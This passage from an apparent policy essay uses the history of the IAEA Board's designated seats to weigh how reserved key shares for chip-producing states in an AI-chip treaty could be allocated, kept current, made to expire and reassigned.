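- A baseline ruleset would let chips go on doing limited work even if their owner's government rejected the latest rules. Aarne and Petrie think this would make shared voting easier to accept, though major states would probably still object to being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. It would be hard to build into early devices, and *Technical Options* warns that nobody could patch a flaw in a permanent fallback without the users' cooperation.
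- A ratchet would allow the rules only to become looser. It would reassure producers, but the signers could not respond to a new danger by tightening them.
- An agreement based on verification would have chips report on their use without enforcing any rules. Nobody could then switch off another state's chips, so a share would be worth much less. Aarne and Petrie think that such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with binding rules, as long as it really dealt with the risks.

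The IAEA Statute could not enter into force until eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This also gave the nuclear leaders influence over whether the Agency came into existence, separate from their seats on the Board. A chip treaty could likewise require ratification by a certain number of named producers before it takes effect, without promising them anything permanent.

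Nuclear states have stayed in the Agency without reserved seats. South Korea, which exports reactors, is not among today's designated members but remains in the Agency. This is only weak evidence that chip-producing states would stay in an agreement without reserved key shares, because the most South Korea risked by staying was an unwelcome resolution.

Aarne and Petrie's model of a race between two blocs helps to show when a share would matter. They calculate that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep a bloc in the agreement if it values winning the race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and would have a 75% chance of winning if it broke the agreement first. A simplified version gives nearly the same answer. If the present balance is worth 1, winning 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe 0, then racing with no risk of catastrophe is worth 0.75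 × 1.5 = 1.125. Multiplying this by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives less than 1 once the risk passes about 11%.

If membership without a veto were worth only 0.8, because other states might turn the rules against the bloc, the risk would have to exceed 29% before staying in became the better choice. The 0.8 is invented, but the threshold rises whenever losing the veto makes membership less valuable. A government frightened enough of an uncontrolled race might join without a reserved share, while one that sees little danger might refuse even with one. The offer of a share makes the most difference to governments in between.

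## Keeping the list current

Governments that gave up sole control of their chips for a reserved share would want to know how long they could keep it, and how other governments could earn one would also need to be clear. The Board chooses its designated members every year, so in principle its list could change as fast as nuclear technology does.

### The first ten, nearly seventy years later

The table shows the designated members at four dates. The first three columns come from Mayhew. The last has the thirteen designated members of 2025–26, with Argentina in place of Brazil because Kommersant lists Brazil among the states elected in September 2026. The Netherlands is the least certain entry, because Italy's elected term has just ended and the two countries may have swapped seats.

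| State | 1957 | 1963 | 1973 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Soviet Union (now Russia), United Kingdom, United States | designated | designated | designated | designated |
| South Africa | designated | designated | designated | designated |
| Brazil | designated | elected | designated | elected |
| Argentina | elected | designated | elected | designated (probably) |
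| Germany | – | – | designated | designated |
| Italy | elected | elected | designated | – |
| China | – | – | – | designated |
| Netherlands | – | – | – | designated (probably) |
| Uranium producers | Czechoslovakia, Portugal | Czechoslovakia, Portugal | category abolished | |
| Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden | Norway | category abolished | |
| Total designated | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13 |

The ten states ranked by technology in the Statute's first designations all still sit on the Board. Nine hold designated seats and Brazil holds an elected one, though all ten held designated seats a year earlier. South Africa is the only one that lost its place against its will, and it later regained it.

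New states joined the technical leaders when the Board grew. The places for these leaders, worldwide and by area, rose from ten in 1957 to twelve in 1973 and thirteen in 1984. West Germany and Italy took the two new places in 1973, and China took the one added in 1984. Since then, Western European states have taken turns holding Italy's old place. On these lists, no state from outside the first ten replaced one of them by overtaking it.

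### Reactors, fuel plants and the two missing states

The next table compares the designated members for 2025–26 with South Korea and Ukraine. The reactor counts are rounded because reactors open and close every year. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors use as fuel, and reprocessing recovers usable material from spent fuel.

| State | Power reactors | Enriches uranium | Reprocesses spent fuel | Designated |
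|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95 | yes | no | yes |
| China | 60 | yes | on a small scale | yes |
| France | 57 | yes | yes | yes |
| Russia | 35 | yes | yes | yes |
| South Korea | 26 | no | no | **no** |
| India | 24 | on a small scale | yes | yes |
| Canada | 17 | no | no | yes |
| Ukraine | 15 | no | no | **no** |
| Japan | 15 running, 33 in all | on a small scale | plant unfinished | yes |
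| United Kingdom | 9 | yes | stopped in 2022 | yes |
| Brazil | 2 | on a small scale | no | yes |
| South Africa | 2 | no | no | yes |
| Netherlands | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Germany | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Australia | 0 | no | no | yes |

Eight of the ten largest reactor fleets belong to designated members, which is good agreement for a rule that nobody has defined. The other two belong to South Korea and Ukraine, the countries that some delegations wanted to add to the list in 1995.

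Germany switched off its last three power reactors in April 2023, and the Board designated it again in 2024 and 2025. This can be defended, because Article VI ranks members by their technology and does not mention electricity. Germany still enriches uranium, makes reactor fuel and runs research reactors, and its firms service nuclear power stations abroad. The defence will weaken as Germany's reactor engineers retire. A Board that wanted to drop Germany would have to decide when a country stops being advanced in a technology it has given up, and the Statute gives no guidance on this.

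Australia does not have this problem, because it only has to lead its own area, South East Asia and the Pacific, where no member has a working power reactor. Australian law forbids building one, but the country mines uranium on a large scale and makes medical isotopes in a modern research reactor. Indonesia has research reactors and has long planned a power station. If it builds one, the Board will have to choose between a uranium exporter and an electricity producer, a comparison for which nobody could agree on weights.

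South Korea has the strongest complaint. It has the world's fifth-largest reactor fleet and built the United Arab Emirates' four reactors, though it neither enriches uranium nor reprocesses spent fuel, partly because its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts both. The Netherlands holds its seat as one of the ten world leaders, which implies that it is ahead of South Korea. The 1989 scoring scheme weights power production and the fuel cycle equally, so on those two items the Dutch lead in enrichment would have to be as large as South Korea's lead in reactors. This is hard to believe because the Netherlands has only one reactor.

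South Korea has instead had to wait for elected seats. It held one in 1957, when it had no reactor of any kind, and another in 1973. The General Conference elected it again in 2021 (American Nuclear Society, *Eleven countries newly elected to IAEA board*, 2021). The Far East has one elected seat of its own and, by convention, a one-third share of a floating seat. A draft list in the IAEA papers of 1997 puts seven states in the area, five of them not designated. If those five took strict turns at two-year terms, each would start a new term every 5 ÷ 1⅓ × 2 = 7.5 years. Kazakhstan joined the area in 2025, which lengthens the interval to nine years.

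Ukraine shares an area with Russia, so it too can only be designated as one of the ten. The 1995 proposal would have raised the ten to twelve for South Korea and Ukraine and added a third new designated seat that would rotate among five other areas, according to the IAEA report of that year. Admitting two states would have taken three seats, at a time when many delegations opposed any increase. Both states would also have depended on an unwritten gentlemen's agreement, which would have had to hold for Ukraine even after Russia seized the power station that contains six of Ukraine's fifteen reactors in 2022.

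### A sound rule or a closed club?

The list has been stable partly because nuclear capability changes slowly. A reactor can take ten years to plan and build and then run for sixty, and a country that has trained thousands of nuclear engineers does not lose them in a decade. The United States, Russia, France and Britain were ahead in 1957 because they had begun in the 1940s, and three of them are still among the four largest operators.

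The Board's errors favour incumbents. Countries whose programmes have shrunk keep their seats, while a country that built a large programme after 1957 can wait decades for one. If the Board were simply applying the criterion of nuclear advancement, some challenger would probably have displaced a weaker incumbent by now. The only clear displacement, when Egypt replaced South Africa in 1977, had nothing to do with nuclear progress.

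Reformers seem to have accepted that no state would be asked to give up its seat. Spain's 1985 plan provided for 20 designated seats, Italy's 1986 plan for 17 and Argentina's for 15. In 1995 the "Sherry Group", members who wanted a larger Board, proposed 25, arguing that many more states now had significant civilian nuclear sectors. The Board could have made room for South Korea at any annual meeting by leaving out a Western European state, whereas adding seats would offend nobody but require an amendment to the Statute.

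The chair's 1997 package set a fixed number of designated seats for each area, which would have let in both missing states without naming them. The Far East would have had three of these seats and Eastern Europe two. Latin America would also have had two, ending the rotation between Argentina and Brazil. The package failed, but the 1999 amendment kept its pattern and gave Africa a second seat, for a total of eighteen designated seats.

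### Four uranium producers named in the treaty

Only Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal could hold the two seats that the 1957 Statute reserved for uranium producers, and none could serve two years running. Mayhew's tables list Czechoslovakia and Portugal in these seats in both 1957 and 1963. This fits a strict alternation between that pair and Belgium and Poland, which would have served in the even years. Both pairs had one state from each side of the Cold War.

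Belgium's claim to a uranium producer's seat rested on mines in the Congo, which became independent in June 1960. Belgium stayed eligible for almost thirteen more years. Gabon, which began mining uranium at about the time Belgium lost its colony, could not apply. Correcting either mistake would have taken an amendment to the treaty, and the members did not agree on one until 1970. It took effect in June 1973 and abolished the whole category.

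The drafters did not name a country for the technical assistance seat, so it could change hands without an amendment. Sweden held it in 1957 and Norway in 1963.

Names can also outlast the states they refer to. If the producers' clause had survived until Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the members would have had to decide whether the Czech Republic, Slovakia or both inherited the claim. The United Nations Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" among the permanent members of the Security Council. The People's Republic of China and Russia hold those seats because other governments agreed, in 1971 and 1991, to read the old names as referring to them.

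### China's short cut

China joined the Board in 1984, six years before the amendment that made room for it came into force. The 1973 wording probably allowed this. Before China joined, the twelve members designated under that wording were the nine states most advanced in atomic energy technology worldwide and the three most advanced in areas that had none of the nine.

One inference from the totals is that the Board counted China among the nine and took India out. India is the most likely state to have moved, though not the only possible one. It would have kept a seat as the most advanced state in the Middle East and South Asia, an area that then had none of the nine. Nine world leaders and four area leaders would have made thirteen designated members and a Board of 35. The amendment that changed "nine" to "ten" left the number of seats the same and, if this reconstruction is right, only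 put India back in the top group.

A vague criterion and an unpublished ranking made it easy to give China a seat. No state lost its seat or had to be told that it had dropped out of the top nine. A published formula would have had to rank China against Canada or Italy on the figures, when China had no working power reactor. Its first began supplying electricity in 1991. The decision was reasonable because China mined and enriched uranium, reprocessed fuel and had nuclear weapons, but it would have been wrong on Spain's test of generating capacity.

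The Board's quick agreement to a new place for China also annoyed states that had been waiting for elected seats. When they raised their own claim again, Canada questioned whether it was proper to return to the subject so soon.

### An amendment that gets no closer

Amending the Statute has taken longer each time. After the General Conference approves a change, two-thirds of all members must accept it, usually through their national treaty procedures. The first enlargement of the Board came into force 16 months after the vote, the second took 32 months, and China's amendment took more than five years. The General Conference approved the current amendment on 1 October 1999 and urged every member to accept it as soon as possible (IAEA, *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute*, 2025), but 27 years later it is still not in force.

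Mayhew counts 68 acceptances of the amendment in 2025, when it needed 120. Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, a register kept by the Dutch government, lists acceptances by Niger and Senegal since then, which bring the total to 70. Timor-Leste recently became the Agency's 182nd member, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026), so the amendment now needs 122 acceptances and is still 52 short.

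Over a longer period, the amendment has lost ground. According to the dates in the Dutch register, 47 states had accepted it by August 2007, 49 short of the 96 then required. In the nineteen years since, 23 more states have accepted it, but new members have raised the requirement by 26. If the requirement had been based only on the 1999 membership of about 130 states, it would have stayed at about 87, which is still more than the number of acceptances.

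Incumbents explain only part of the delay. The register lists no acceptance from the United States, Russia, China, India or Australia, though all five would probably keep their designated seats either way. The other eight designated members for 2025–26 have accepted, and acceptances from these five would bring the total to only 75. South Korea, which had the most to gain, was the second state to accept, in February 2000. Five years later its delegate complained that members "should not conduct themselves indefinitely as though there were no agreement".

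The most surprising absences are among the states that campaigned for a larger Board. Of the five that proposed more elected seats in 1977, Libya and Pakistan have accepted the amendment, but Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. Only ten of the Agency's roughly fifty African members are in the register. Getting a treaty change through a parliament takes officials' time, and a government that expects the amendment to fail has little reason to make the effort.

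Besides acceptances, the amendment requires a list that puts every member in one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt the list and the General Conference must confirm it, in each case by 90% of those present and voting. If everyone voted, four of the 35 Board members or nineteen of the 182 General Conference members could block it.

The 90% rule was a concession to the Arab states. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on their behalf that they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. The next year Slovenia, whose ambassador chaired the Board, proposed a 90% majority instead of two-thirds. It also proposed requiring consensus within each affected area for any later change to the list. The Agency has about twenty Arab members, so together they can probably block any list they dislike. They might have refused the whole amendment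 without this protection, but the protection may also keep the amendment from ever taking effect.

There is little sign of an agreed list. The 1997 draft, which sorted states by "geographical proximity", put Israel and Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia. By 2024 sympathisers of the excluded states were suggesting the Western Europe group for Israel, and Kazakhstan is now in the Far East group. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said that the mere existence of one would be politically untouchable, and others said that there were several.

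### Chip leaders in 2016, 2021 and 2026

Chip production changes faster than this. The table compares the stages that matter most to an AI chip at three dates. The entries for 2016 and 2021 are judgments about which firms were ahead, because nobody then published counts of AI chips like those available now.

| Stage | About 2016 | About 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | United States | United States, with China well behind | United States, with China well behind |
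| Most advanced factories | United States (Intel), with South Korea and Taiwan close | Taiwan, then South Korea | Taiwan, far ahead |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea, then United States |
| States leading a stage | United States, South Korea | United States, South Korea, Taiwan | United States, South Korea, Taiwan |

In 2016 Intel's factories made transistors at least as dense as anyone else's, and a panel would probably have named it the most advanced chipmaker. Delays to its next processes let TSMC and Samsung pass it within a few years. A treaty signed in 2016 that gave reserved shares only to the leader at each stage would have left out Taiwan, which now makes about nine-tenths of leading-edge processors.

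The list would have been better, even in 2016, if its drafters had asked which state fabricated the AI chips on sale. The answer would have been Taiwan in 2016, in 2021 and today. TSMC made Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016, the P100, because Intel made few chips for other firms. The wording "most advanced", borrowed from the IAEA, would have pointed the drafters to Intel.

A list with five places would have aged reasonably well. For design and fabrication together, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China were plausible choices at all three dates, though China's claim was weak in 2016. The fifth place would have been less stable. In 2021 Britain had a good case because of Graphcore, a Bristol firm that sold its own AI processors to data centres. SoftBank of Japan bought Graphcore in 2024, and Japan now has the better claim, through Rapidus. A list fixed in 2021 would need one change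 today, though few people would call either Britain or Japan essential.

Ten years is too short a period to test whether a list of leading chip producers will stay current. In the second half of the 1980s, Japanese firms made about three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the ordinary memory from which high-bandwidth memory later developed. South Korean firms overtook them in the 1990s. Elpida, the last large Japanese producer, went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it. If a 1986 treaty had reserved a share for the leader in memory chips and named Japan, Japan would still have held that share a quarter of a century after losing the lead. No reversal that large affected the nuclear list of 1957.

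### Recalculating every year

Spain's 1982 plan, which called for ranking states each year by generating capacity, would have removed Germany from the list in 2024. A chip arrangement could likewise recalculate its list each year from published production estimates.

A list recalculated every year can change as quickly after an accident as after a real decline. Japan shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and none ran from September 2013 to August 2015. A rule based on electricity produced would have removed Japan, though its engineers still knew how to build reactors, and brought it back after the restarts. An earthquake in Taiwan or a factory fire in South Korea could cause the same kind of temporary removal from a chip list. Averaging over three years would smooth out most such shocks.

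Measurement error also calls for a margin. With estimates as rough as Epoch AI's, a challenger's figure could be too high by a factor of 1.5 and the incumbent's too low by the same factor. To be sure of being ahead, the challenger would need an estimate 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the incumbent's. Requiring that margin would prevent a share from moving because of a statistical error, but it would also protect incumbents. A challenger whose output grew 30% a year relative to the incumbent's would need about three years to go from equal output to 2.25 times as much. At 10% a year, it would need more than eight. The treaty should reduce the margin as the data improve, which would shorten the wait.

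A formula also does not guarantee that members will adopt its results. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a published formula for the quotas that largely determine its members' votes, and it must review the quotas at least every five years. Changing them takes 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16%, enough for a veto. China has about 6% of the votes and about a sixth of the world economy. In its 2023 review the IMF raised all quotas by the same proportion, which left their relative sizes unchanged. Updating the list of holders is harder still with a split key, because even a correct new list has no effect until enough of the current holders take part in resharing.

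### Expiry dates

The IAEA's designations expire every year, but the same states return. An expiry date therefore keeps the list current only if renewal requires a new justification. A treaty could let the whole entitlement to reserved shares lapse after, say, ten years unless the parties adopt it again.

The NPT's drafters gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, partly because states without nuclear weapons wanted to see whether the nuclear powers would keep their promises. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and the states without weapons gave up a deadline that had been one of their few means of pressure. Holders of reserved chip shares would presumably press for indefinite extension too.

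The parties would also need to decide what happens if they reach the deadline without a new list. If the old list continues, its members gain from delay. If the reserved shares lapse without replacement, the remaining holders may be too few to sign new firmware, and chips that need it every three months would soon stop working. Turning the lapsed shares into elected ones would avoid both problems and give producers a reason to settle early. The shares would still have to be handed over before the deadline, since a key share does not stop working by itself.

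### Leaving names out of the text

Belgium remained listed as a uranium producer for thirteen years after it lost the colony that mined its uranium, which is a good reason not to name states in a treaty. A rule that names no states could also cover Taiwan, whose name would make the text harder for many governments to sign.

Drafters can get around a ban on naming states by describing them instead. A share for "the state whose firms make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines" belongs to the Netherlands just as if the treaty named it, and it would become meaningless if a different method replaced those machines. Governments can also move the names into side agreements, as supporters of South Korea and Ukraine proposed in 1995. African and Middle Eastern states had already learned in 1957 that they could not rely on an unwritten understanding.

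The parties also need a written list of names, because the current holders have to know where to send each new share. The list belongs in an annex that the parties can replace by a decision, while the treaty itself contains only the criteria and the procedure. The argument over Taiwan would then come up when the parties adopted the annex, after China had signed the treaty or refused to.

### Changing the list without ratification

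Some treaties already let their members change an annex without going back to parliaments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to an annex can take effect if no member objects within 90 days, and an objection sends it to the full conference. Members used this procedure after the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. In November 2019 they added the family of nerve agents used against him to the list of banned chemicals, and the change took effect the following June. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, allows a qualified majority to tighten the timetables for phasing out chemicals it already covers, and the change binds even members who voted against it.

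Neither treaty uses the fast route to redistribute power among its members. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the rules for council seats in an article, and amending it requires ratification and fails if any member votes against the change. Governments will let others update a list of chemicals more readily than a list of which states hold votes. The American Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, would scrutinize a text that let foreign governments reassign control over American chips without its further consent.

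A producer that lost its place in a quick vote could also leave the arrangement before the handover was complete, while its old share still worked. To guard against this, the treaty could require two-thirds of the reserved holders, as well as two-thirds of all parties, to approve each new annex. With five reserved shares, however, two producers could then protect each other indefinitely. Excluding the state under review from the count would help a little, because approval would need only three of the other four holders and a single ally could no longer block its removal.
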